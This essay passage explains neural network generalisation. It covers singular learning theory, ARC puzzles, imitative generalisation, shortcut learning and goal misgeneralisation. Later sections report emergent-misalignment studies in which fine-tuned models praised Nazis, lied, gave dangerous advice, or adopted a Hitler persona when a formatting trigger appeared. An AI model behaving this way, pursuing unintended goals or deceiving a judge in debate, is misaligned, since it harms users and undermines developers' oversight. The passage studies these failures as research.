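That may reconcile the experiments, but the shape of the network also matters. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified model in which the learner builds a matrix as a product of others. It proves that guess and check generalises worse as the factors get wider, eventually doing worse than gradient descent, and generalises better as the number of factors grows. There is equally good evidence that gradient descent isn't the only source of generalisation and that it contributes a lot in some settings.

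The volumes show only which functions are typical. Whether a typical function generalises well still depends on the target, as Pakman and colleagues point out.

### What to count

Nearly all the functions that fit a training set are wrong almost everywhere else, so counting functions suggests that a network should generalise terribly. Counting weight settings can give the opposite answer, and two simple models show why. The first predicts wx, with w drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The second predicts abx, with a and b each drawn uniformly from the same range. Both can compute exactly the same functions, the lines through the origin with slopes from −1 to 1.

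| Model | Slope within 0.01 of 0 | Slope within 0.01 of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| wx | 1% of settings | 1% of settings |
| abx | 5.6% of settings | 0.7% of settings |

A product is close to zero whenever either factor is, so the second model favours flat lines. If the model were (1 − ab)x instead, it would favour slopes close to 1. A model's *parameter–function map*, the way it turns weights into functions, therefore determines which functions are common.

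In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticised the argument that training will probably produce AI systems that scheme against their developers, because more of the possible goals would lead to scheming than not. They answered that the same reasoning, applied to functions, would prove that neural networks always overfit, which they don't. Evan Hubinger replied that their overfitting argument counts functions when it should count the programs or weight settings that compute them. Counting those gives no reason to expect overfitting.

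Hubinger's correction seems right about the overfitting argument. But counting weight settings is not neutral either, because it requires choosing a distribution for the weights. In the Boolean experiments, changing the spread of that distribution from 1 to 8 spoiled generalisation. For small networks, researchers have measured the result of this count by sampling, but nobody can get it by listing the possible outcomes, whether functions or goals, and treating them as equally likely.

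### Does singular learning theory explain the bias?

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* studies models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. It treats learning as Bayesian updating of a distribution over weights. For a given solution, the share of nearby settings with a loss within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε^λ when ε gets small, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. A lower λ means that more of the nearby settings fit almost as well, and in the theory such solutions receive most of the probability as data accumulate. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a popular introduction, presents this account as an alternative to the usual explanation that gradient descent settles in broad valleys of the loss.

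Joar Skalse disputes that singular learning theory explains generalisation. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), he grants that the theory favours solutions with a low learning coefficient but denies that these must be simple functions. His example is a fifteen-parameter model that learns polynomials of degree up to four, in which the coefficient of x⁴ is the product of five parameters. The theory applies to this model, yet by his account it would favour a more complicated polynomial over a simpler one that fits equally well. More data would eventually correct this, but ordinary statistical theory already covers that case, and the question is why networks do well with relatively few examples.

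Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, doubted at first whether the polynomials in the example ranked that way, but agreed that one could build a model in which they did. He then separated two questions. The first is how a model with far more weights than examples can generalise at all, which he thinks the theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people care about. He conceded that the theory does not yet answer the second question, and Skalse replied that this was exactly his own criticism of the theory.

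Murfet still thinks the theory makes progress on the harder question. With n examples, the expected loss on new data is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the lowest loss available and ν measures how much the fit fluctuates. If λ + ν is 50, for example, 10,000 examples bring the expected loss within 0.005 of L₀. This turns the question into why L₀, λ and ν are low for networks trained on natural data. Skalse accepts that the reduction is not trivial, but expects to learn more from studying the parameter–function map directly.

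His own explanation is that simple functions occupy exponentially more of the weight space, and that gradient descent behaves roughly like random sampling from the weights that fit the training set. Another participant in the discussion objected to the second claim. Networks trained on modular addition sometimes memorise their examples even though a general solution exists, which is hard to explain if training is just a form of sampling. The experiments on grokking support the objection, since the length of the delay before a network generalises depends on the training setup.

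Even if both claims hold, they explain only why networks learn simple functions. Skalse explains why those functions predict well by relying on the familiar assumption that real problems tend to have simple answers.

### Photographs and tables

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, describe regularities in photographs that suit a network's preferences. Neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar brightness, except at the edges of objects. This holds at every scale, so an enlarged part of a picture has similar statistics to the whole. Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek measured this in the 1990s using photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. The power of the variation in brightness fell roughly as the inverse square of spatial frequency, so patterns twice as fine had about a quarter of the power. Most photographs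 that people collect also show something definite, and few show an animal halfway between a cat and a dog.

A preference for functions with small weights suits such data, because these functions tend to change slowly over short distances. Refinetti and colleagues trained networks on artificial versions of CIFAR images that shared only the simpler statistics of the originals. Their results suggest that networks first use averages and pairwise relations between pixels, and only later use relations among several pixels at once. Batterman and Woodward find that relations among three pixels separate handwritten sevens from fours better than relations between two pixels do.

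In a table of data, by contrast, a row might contain a person's age, postcode and blood pressure, and there is no reason for adjacent columns to have similar values or for the answer to change smoothly from one postcode to the next. In comparisons from 2022 that Batterman and Woodward cite, neural networks did considerably worse on tables than methods based on decision trees, which split the data one question at a time. Those results are for particular networks, so they don't rule out a network that can handle tables.

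Batterman and Woodward argue that a preference for small weights cannot explain generalisation without reference to the data, even if it makes the effective hypothesis class smaller, because the preference is the same when the labels are shuffled, yet the network then learns nothing useful about new images. They conclude that no ordering of hypotheses, whether by smoothness, number of parameters or anything else, can be best for every domain.

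Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023) that real data sets share enough structure for one flexible learner with a preference for simplicity to do well on many of them. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from seemingly unrelated domains, and that language models tended to generate simple sequences even before training. The learner's bias must still match the data, but the shared structure lets one bias match many data sets. This is compatible with the results on tables, because a bias can be much better than none and still do worse than one that suits the problem better.

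Someone who defends a learned function as typical of what networks learn therefore needs evidence that the networks' bias suits the problem. Image statistics and years of held-out tests provide plenty of this evidence for photographs, but there is none for the three pairs in the nineteen-number case, because nobody has said what the numbers measure.

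## What a person would conclude from the same data

In the nineteen-number case, most people will answer that f(0) is 0 without knowing what the numbers measure. We could use such answers as the standard, and call a generalisation reasonable if a person who had absorbed the training set would make it. To apply this standard, we would show the examples to a group of people, ask each for the output at a new input, and compare the network's output with theirs. People's answers also depend on what they expected before they saw the data, so this method gives a clear answer only where people have similar expectations.

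### How people continue a curve

Psychologists study *function learning* by showing people some values of a function and asking them to predict others. *The Human Kernel* (Wilson, Dann and colleagues, 2015) reports that in almost all of these experiments people favour straight lines, especially the line through zero with slope 1, which is f1. So the answer f(0) = 0 may partly reflect a habit that people bring to any such problem.

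Wilson and colleagues tried to measure such habits using *Gaussian processes*, a type of prior over curves. Each Gaussian process has a *kernel*, a formula for how closely a curve's heights at two inputs tend to agree. Depending on the kernel, the prior gives most of its weight to smooth, jagged or repeating curves. They treated each person's continuation of a curve as a random draw from what that person thought possible, then searched for the kernel that made the continuations most probable. They first tested this method on simulated learners whose kernel they knew. One continuation was too few to recover the kernel, but twenty were enough to recover it approximately, even though the data the learners saw came from a different kernel.

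In one experiment, 20 people continued six curves, the last of which repeated the first. On the repeat, they were more confident and better at judging how much the curve varied overall. They still overestimated how similar distant parts of the curve would be, which suggests a bias that a little practice doesn't remove.

In another experiment, closer to our question, people saw five points and seven curves that all agreed with them, and ranked the curves by how well they explained the points. Four sets of points, each shown to 50 people, gave 200 rankings. The most popular curve got 37% of the first places. The curve that had actually produced the points got between 15% and 18%, as did each of two smoother curves. The three most wiggly curves together got at most 18%.

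The popular curve was the one with the highest *marginal likelihood*, a statistical criterion that favours simple explanations. The marginal likelihood of a family of functions is the probability that a member picked at random would produce the data. In the nineteen-number case, one linear function in 361 gives the three recorded outputs, but only 19 of the 130,321 cubics do, or one in 6,859. The criterion therefore prefers the linear family by 19 to 1, even if we start with no preference between the two. (It can't separate the linear family from the equally small one around f2, where one member in 361 also fits.)

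People share a bias against wiggly curves, but the most popular curve received just over a third of the first-place rankings, and it was not the true one. When 40 people continued a sawtooth pattern, their answers fell into three groups, one of which kept the sawtooth.

### Puzzles with one accepted answer

People agree much more about the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. There are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to fill a ten-by-ten grid with ten colours, and for each one some function fits all the demonstrations and produces it. An answer is therefore correct only given certain expectations about the rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues explain in *Distinguishing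 Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) that Chollet relied on expectations that nearly everyone has, about objects, counting and simple geometry, together with a preference for simple combinations of these.

How well people do depends on who takes the test and how one counts. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on a yearly competition, says that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, and solved every puzzle between them. The average on a somewhat easier public set was 64%. For the harder ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. This is true of the puzzles left after selection, so it shows that one can find puzzles on which people converge, but not that people usually converge.

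ConceptARC is a simpler collection of 480 puzzles about ideas such as "inside and outside". People got 73% of them right on the first attempt. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives 91%, but that figure isn't limited to first attempts. GPT-4 scored 25% at the time.

Models have since caught up on the oldest puzzles. Beger and colleagues report that soon after the 2024 competition, an early version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at low effort and 88% at high effort. On ARC-AGI-2, the best commercial model scored 37.6% at the end of the 2025 contest, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the competition. That figure is now about a year old. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the demonstrations with small interactive environments where solvers gather their own data, so it is a less direct test of what a person would conclude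 from a fixed list.

A single right answer is also weak evidence that the solver has the rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids, and checked by hand that a person could infer each rule without ambiguity. They tested only models with openly available weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%. If its successes had been spread randomly across the test grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. So it probably had a rule that works on every grid for some puzzles, and a rule that works on only some grids for many others.

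### Right answers from unexpected rules

Beger and colleagues, from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, looked at the rules themselves. They gave the ConceptARC puzzles to three models from 2025 in the usual text form, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. Each model had to return a grid and state its rule in words. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that used the intended idea, those that fit the demonstrations without using it, and those that did not fit. The table gives the results in per cent for models that could also run Python code. The last four columns cover correct grids only.

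| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| People | 73 | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because almost a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to judge. Leaving those out raises the human figure to 9%.

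The unintended rules fit the training examples, but hardly anyone would think of them. In one puzzle, people remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that encodes their colour, and remove the first two. In another, the answer is the colour in the middle of a strip. Claude's rule took the rarest numbers in the strip and returned the second smallest of them, which happened to be right. Renumbering the colours would change what these rules return, but a person looking at the coloured grids would see no difference.

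Beger and colleagues tried something similar on a newer model, GPT-5.2, replacing the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?". On public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, its accuracy was 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%. Beger and colleagues call these experiments preliminary, but it is hard to see why the choice of symbols would affect a solver that had found the rule a person would find.

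The comparison with people is not quite fair, because people saw coloured pictures while the models were given digits. A person given only the digits might also notice that 8 is larger than 3, but nobody has tested this. When the models were given pictures instead, their grids were much less accurate, but they often described the right idea. For o3, 29% of the grids were correct and 40% of the rules were the intended ones. "The same data" is therefore ambiguous, because a person's conclusion can depend on how the data is displayed.

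### Why Christiano thinks networks have the wrong prior

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed that human judgement should help choose the learned function. He argues that a network fitted in the ordinary way has the wrong prior. Depending on the training method, the result is the function with the smallest weights, the one that gradient descent finds most easily, or the one that best survives dropout. None of these preferences is close to what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the data, and he expects Solomonoff's prior to go wrong too.

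Networks need more examples than people do. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the demonstrations for their puzzles. It got 17.6% of the test grids right with three demonstrations per puzzle and 77.4% with 24. The higher score beat every large model they tested with three demonstrations.

Christiano worries more about questions whose answers nobody can check. Suppose we train a system on questions that people can check, then ask it ones they can't. "Give the true answer" and "give the answer that will look best to the people checking" both fit the training set, and the second may well be easier for a network to learn.

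### Learning the prior

Christiano calls his proposal *learning the prior*. It concerns a labelled training set D and a collection D* of new inputs, which may come from a different distribution. If both are small, we don't need a network at all, because somebody can read D and then label everything in D*. If only D* is large, people can label a random sample of it, and a network can learn from those labels. The difficult case is a training set of billions of examples, which no one can read. People then have to work from a set of notes, Z, which might contain rules of thumb, estimates and background assumptions. The procedure goes like this:

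1. People judge how probable the notes are before looking at the data. This gives P(Z).
2. People take the notes as true, look at one input x, and say how probable each output y is. This gives P(y | x, Z).
3. A search finds the notes Z* that maximise log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), where the sum runs over all the examples in D. The search needs far more judgements than people can make, so models trained to imitate their judgements supply most of them.
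4. People use Z* to label a random sample of D*.
5. A network learns from these labels alone, and labels the rest of D*.

The formula in step 3 is Bayes' rule. If the examples are independent, the probability of the notes given the data is proportional to P(Z) times the product of P(y | x, Z) over all examples, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Z* is therefore the set of notes a person would find most probable if they could take in the whole training set, although no one has to consider more than one example at a time.

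In step 4, people apply the lessons of the old data to the new inputs. The network only has to generalise from a random sample to the rest of the same collection, where the i.i.d. assumption holds and held-out tests are informative. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, calls it *imitative generalisation* because the network imitates how people generalise.

### Huskies on snow

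Barnes's example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. People who don't know the breeds then label new photographs, in which some of the huskies stand on grass. A network might learn to label a picture "husky" when there is a lot of white in its lower half, because this rule fits the training set as well as any description of the dog.

To see how step 3 deals with this, suppose there are 1,000 training photographs, and that people following either of two sets of notes give the recorded label a probability of 0.99 each time. Suppose also that, before seeing any data, they give the sensible notes a probability of one in a thousand and the strange ones one in a million. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

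| Notes | log P(Z) | Sum over the photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf | −6.9 | −10.1 | −17.0 |
| A husky is a picture whose lower half is mostly white | −13.8 | −10.1 | −23.9 |

The photographs contribute equally to both totals, so people's conclusion depends on their prior. They then use the first set of notes to label a sample of the new photographs, and they recognise the huskies on grass. The network trained on this sample gets examples of huskies on both snow and grass, so snow is no longer enough to identify the breed.

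This works only because the two sets of notes fit equally well. Resembling a wolf is a vaguer description than being white at the bottom. If that vagueness lowered the probability the sensible notes gave the recorded label from 0.99 to 0.98, they would lose about 0.01 per photograph, and the snow rule would overtake them after about 680 photographs. Barnes raises the related problem that people recognise dogs largely without words, so written notes may do worse than showing somebody the pictures. She grants that nobody needs the scheme for huskies, since labellers could use a guide to dog breeds. It is meant for problems where no such guide exists and there is too much data for people to write one.

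Step 5 also has a limit. It controls only the network's average error, so the network could still give a disastrous answer to one input in a million. Christiano accepts this and would look to other methods for such cases.

### Notes too large to judge

For a hard problem, Christiano imagines notes that are more like a library than a few pages, and it is unclear how anyone could estimate P(Z), the probability that everything in them is true. If the library contains 1,000 independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability that all are true is about 0.00004. If the statements are either all true or all false, it is 0.99. P(Z) therefore depends on how the statements are related, and a person can think about only a few of them at once.

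Geoffrey Irving, Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger asked in 2022 whether judgements about small groups of statements might be enough. In a discussion of the whole proposal later that year, Becker-Kahn used a four-sided die to show that they are not enough in general. Here is a slight variation on that example. Take three statements about one roll:

- The result is 1 or 2.
- The result is 1 or 3.
- The result is 2 or 3.

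Each statement has a probability of 1/2, and any two of them are both true with probability 1/4, but the three can never all be true. If the third statement becomes "the result is 1 or 4", the probabilities for single statements and pairs stay the same, but all three are true when the die shows 1. Someone who can consider only two statements at a time therefore can't tell the contradictory notes from the consistent ones.

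Irving doubts that real notes fall into small, largely unrelated groups of statements, as one might hope. A model that generates statements can usually get from a sentence about huskies to one about ripe tomatoes in many tiny steps, each sentence nearly the same as the last. Every statement then has many others close to it, and groups have no natural boundaries. Christiano suggested letting AI systems debate the merits of the notes in front of a human judge. But a dishonest debater could point out that any two of the three statements about the die can be true together, and the judge might wrongly conclude that all three can.

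The notes might be a neural network rather than text. Barnes considers a network with written annotations, such as "this unit detects dogs' ears". People could then use patterns that nobody can put into words, but they would also have to spot false annotations, because a snow detector labelled "husky" would still fit the training set well. Irving thinks the notes will probably end up as a network's weights. Becker-Kahn observes that judging them would then be much the same task as working out what a trained network does, which the scheme was supposed to spare us.

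Barnes described imitative generalisation as a research proposal with too many open questions to count as an algorithm, and no one appears to have published a working version of the whole scheme since. Of the experiments above, the closest is by Beger and colleagues, who read each model's rule, checked whether it accounted for the demonstrations, and decided whether it used the idea the puzzle was about. People would do roughly the same in the first two steps of imitative generalisation. It was feasible here because most of the rules were only a few sentences long, and even so, pairs of annotators agreed on only 85% of a sample of 192 rules.

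### When people are wrong, divided or outdone

If the target is f2, anyone who answers 0 is wrong, even if most people give that answer. The ranking experiment shows that a majority can be wrong, since people preferred another curve to the true one by about two to one. One can still call their choice reasonable, because none of the five points counted against it. But a network trained to generalise as people do will also reproduce their mistakes.

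When people disagree, the standard needs another rule. We could accept any answer that a fair number of people give, but then several incompatible functions would count as reasonable. We could also pick better judges, such as botanists for papayas, but picking the judges is then a way of choosing between functions, much as picking a hypothesis class is.

A strict version of the standard would also forbid good inferences that no person would make. Beger and colleagues generally want models to share human concepts, but they make an exception for scientific data such as protein sequences, where the aim is to find patterns that people have missed. Christiano saw the same difficulty in his own scheme. He wants predictions at least as good as those of a network trained directly, but someone working from a few pages of notes will predict less well than someone who has spent years practising on the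 data. His scheme therefore needs notes the size of a library, which are hard to judge.

Defenders of the scheme reply that people can defer to a network if they conclude that its bias predicts better than their own. Somebody who has seen years of held-out tests may reasonably accept a protein structure they would never have guessed. In such a case the tests provide most of the justification. The three pairs come with no such tests, and people would answer 0 whether the person who wrote them had f1 or f2 in mind.

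## The function the designers meant

Suppose the person who wrote down the three pairs meant f2. Then the correct output at x = 0, by the standard of the *intended function*, is 9, no matter how many people would answer 0. Let g be the function the designers want and X the set of inputs on which they want it. By this standard, a learned function f is correct if f(x) = g(x) for every x in X.

This resembles exact learning, but exact learning compares f with the function that produced the labels, which need not be g. Imagine that the writer means f2 and asks an assistant for its values at 4, 8 and 11. The assistant misreads the request and uses f1. All three values come out right, because f1 and f2 agree there. If the test wheel also carries only those three numbers, the standards give these verdicts:

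| Standard | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the data | correct | correct |
| Low error on fresh examples | correct | correct |
| Right on all nineteen inputs, compared with the function that produced the labels | correct | wrong |
| Shortest polynomial | correct | wrong |
| What a model with one weight learns | correct | wrong |
| What most people would conclude | correct | wrong |
| What the writer meant | wrong | correct |

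The writer's intention is a fact, but it isn't in the training set.

An intention can also be incomplete. If the designers of a classifier for cars and bicycles never thought about four-wheeled pedal vehicles, g has no value for a photograph of one, and the network can't be wrong about it until somebody decides which label it should get.

### Shortcuts

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement. But when the researchers moved the shapes so that position no longer indicated which shape it was, the network did no better than random guessing.

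At least three rules fit the training pictures. A classifier could use shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. People usually use shape, but this network had learned to use position. Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a *shortcut* if it works on the training set and on fresh examples from the same distribution, but fails on other inputs where the intended rule works.

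Geirhos and colleagues say that the network could not have inferred the difference from its training data, and that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". If someone wanted a device that reports which corners are occupied, position would be the intended rule and shape the shortcut.

Their best-known practical case is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use the rate of pneumonia there in its predictions. Suppose two hospitals supply equally many scans, and 90% of the scans from one and 10% of those from the other show pneumonia. A rule that uses only the token is right 90% of the time, including on held-out scans from the same hospitals. Its average error is respectably low, but the doctors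 wanted a classifier that based its predictions on the lungs.

### A definition of goal misgeneralisation

A shortcut may be more serious in a system that acts. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a function from observations to actions. It receives numerical rewards as it acts, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. In a new setting, the agent may get stuck, or it may skilfully do something nobody wanted.

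Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that covers only the skilful failures. They begin with a *scoring function*, which rates the system's performance and stands for the intended goal. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning would make it perform the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if it performs the task well there with no further tuning. A model that did well in training then shows goal misgeneralisation in a test setting if:

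1. it has the capabilities needed for the intended goal;
2. its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal;
3. its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal or to want anything. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

One of their examples uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights. Its prompt contained ten worked examples of evaluating expressions like x + y − 3, each with two unknowns. The model was supposed to ask the user for the unknown values and then answer. It did this for expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The rules "ask for whatever is unknown, then answer" and "ask at least one question, then answer" both fit all ten examples.

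### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for getting the coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agent still coped with the obstacles, but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

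"Go to the coin", "go right" and "go to the wall" all lead to the same place in every training level. To tell the last two apart, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. A separate part of the system, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates at the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to those estimates. One training run had therefore produced two different rules, neither of which was the intended one.

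The score alone would not have shown this clearly. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that an agent trained this way on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. The trained agent picked up coins on its route and ran past the others.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. When just 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and larger percentages helped further. "Go right" and "go to the coin" earn different rewards only in those levels.

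A few counterexamples in the training data are not always enough to teach an agent the function its designers meant. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, going to the corner no longer fit the training data perfectly, but agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

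In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of the cases that counted. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines. If the designers had wanted yellow things, the same behaviour would be correct, and if they had never considered the question, it would be neither correct nor a misgeneralisation.

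### Insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were coding requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers contained no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

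How often it happened depended on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions the original researchers picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions they fixed in advance.

The original study had two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other, called "educational", kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Models trained on either dataset did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests.

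What could a learner conclude from the insecure code? All the examples are coding requests, so they leave every other kind of question blank. At least four rules fit:

| Rule | Request for code | "How do I make a quick buck?" |
|---|---|---|
| Write insecure code and otherwise behave as before | insecure code | ordinary advice |
| Do poor work on every task | insecure code | poor advice |
| Act with malice towards people | insecure code | harmful advice |
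| Act with malice if the prompt resembles a coding task | insecure code | ordinary advice, unless the question looks like a coding task |

The dataset doesn't show that behaviour elsewhere should stay the same, although most people would call the first rule the narrow one and might assume that the model should learn it. The educational dataset contains the same code but also fits a fifth rule, "do what the user asks", which the model already followed before fine-tuning. The original dataset doesn't fit that rule, because its users hadn't asked for flaws.

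Models can give misaligned answers even after training on harmless behaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and the models then gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. The examples are consistent with malice, but it is hard to see how they support it.

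In other cases the examples point clearly towards a broad conclusion. The group that reported emergent misalignment later fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography. One answer names Wagner as a favourite composer, as many people would. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. According to Dubiński and colleagues, when the prompt included that instruction, the trained model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers and became broadly misaligned. Without the instruction it behaved normally. A person who read all 90 answers might well think of Hitler too. So a model can generalise broadly in a way that people also would, and still not do what the developer wanted, if the developer only meant to teach it some answers.

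### The same examples, different models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models from four families, the largest with 671 billion weights. They trained each open model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code as a control, because any fine-tuning can make a model's answers somewhat worse. GPT-4o became misaligned again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one run. On a scale from 0 to 10, insecure code lowered DeepSeek's alignment score by 3.1 points more than secure code in one run and by 4.4 in the other. For Qwen the differences were 1.0 and 1.2.

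The examples were the same throughout, so they can't by themselves determine how broadly a model generalises from them, and the amount of training matters too. In one run, DeepSeek had acquired 93% of its skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40 and had shown no significant misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of the skill.

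In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training schedules that would produce a better-behaved model that fit the training data equally well, and found no strong examples. The two results are compatible, since a model stopped early usually fits its training set a little less well. Together they suggest that a narrow rule exists but that training to a close fit tends to move the model away from it, at least in susceptible models.

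### Can anyone predict the breadth?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is an ordinary and predictable kind of generalisation. Before fine-tuning a model, they recorded its internal activations on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and used these to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how evil it was. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and score was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering.

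The headline correlation is somewhat inflated because it uses the layer of each network that gave the best result, though many other layers showed the same pattern. GPT-5.4's scores also agreed only moderately with human scores. Still, the result makes it much less plausible that fine-tuning simply switches the whole model from good to evil.

Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data without changing its content. They rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that return the bad advice, and insecure code as replies to people seeking advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. If the model had learned only "be malicious", it is unclear why the format would matter so much.

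The main rival explanation is that models learn a *persona*, a character that shows up in many situations. Tan and colleagues suggest that the training data look malicious to the model and move it away from its usual role as a helpful assistant. Li and colleagues object that when they prompted models to play an evil character, the answers showed no relation to distance, whereas fine-tuned models' answers did. This counts against a complete change of character, but less against a persona that appears mainly in contexts resembling the training data. Dubiński and colleagues interpret their results roughly as a persona of this kind.

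*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds that an earlier round of fine-tuning made a later one generalise more broadly to new contexts, even when the two rounds taught different behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the breadth as still contested, and notes that measured rates change substantially if a different judge scores the same answers.

Even a complete theory of this effect would only let developers predict which function a network will learn. Li and colleagues call emergent misalignment "expected generalization", meaning that it can be predicted from the model and the data. The function might then count as normal compared with what networks typically learn, but it would still be wrong because it isn't the one the developers meant.

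### Is "misgeneralisation" a misnomer?

It seems odd to say that a learned function generalised wrongly if it fits all its training data. One could instead blame the people who chose the data. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objects to the word "misgeneralization" for a related reason in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*.

Soares describes two AI systems that both seem to make people happy during training. One pursues a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases, but later locks people in cells and fills them with opiates. The other has a mixture of goals, none of them happiness, that happened to produce the right behaviour until its circumstances changed. He thinks "misgeneralisation" is a misleading term for both systems, especially the second. He compares them to the products of evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants. People later invented condoms,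 but they had never been pursuing genetic fitness, so they hadn't extended a concept of it incorrectly.

Steven Byrnes answers in the comments that "generalisation" need not be something the AI does deliberately. The system is trained in some situations and acts in others, and how it acts in those others is how it generalised. The "mis" expresses the programmer's point of view, as when she says that her code did the wrong thing. Another commenter accepts this but finds the word "misgeneralisation" unhelpful, because it implies that some natural, correct generalisation exists. He suggests "malgeneralization" for an outcome that somebody didn't like, though he worries that people would take it to mean malicious generalisation.

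Others defend the term by pointing to behaviour. During training, "goes for the coin", "goes right" and "maximises its reward" describe the CoinRun agent equally well. Once the coin is moved, one of them no longer fits. This defence requires no view about what the agent was really pursuing, and the behavioural reading is close to Shah and colleagues' definition.

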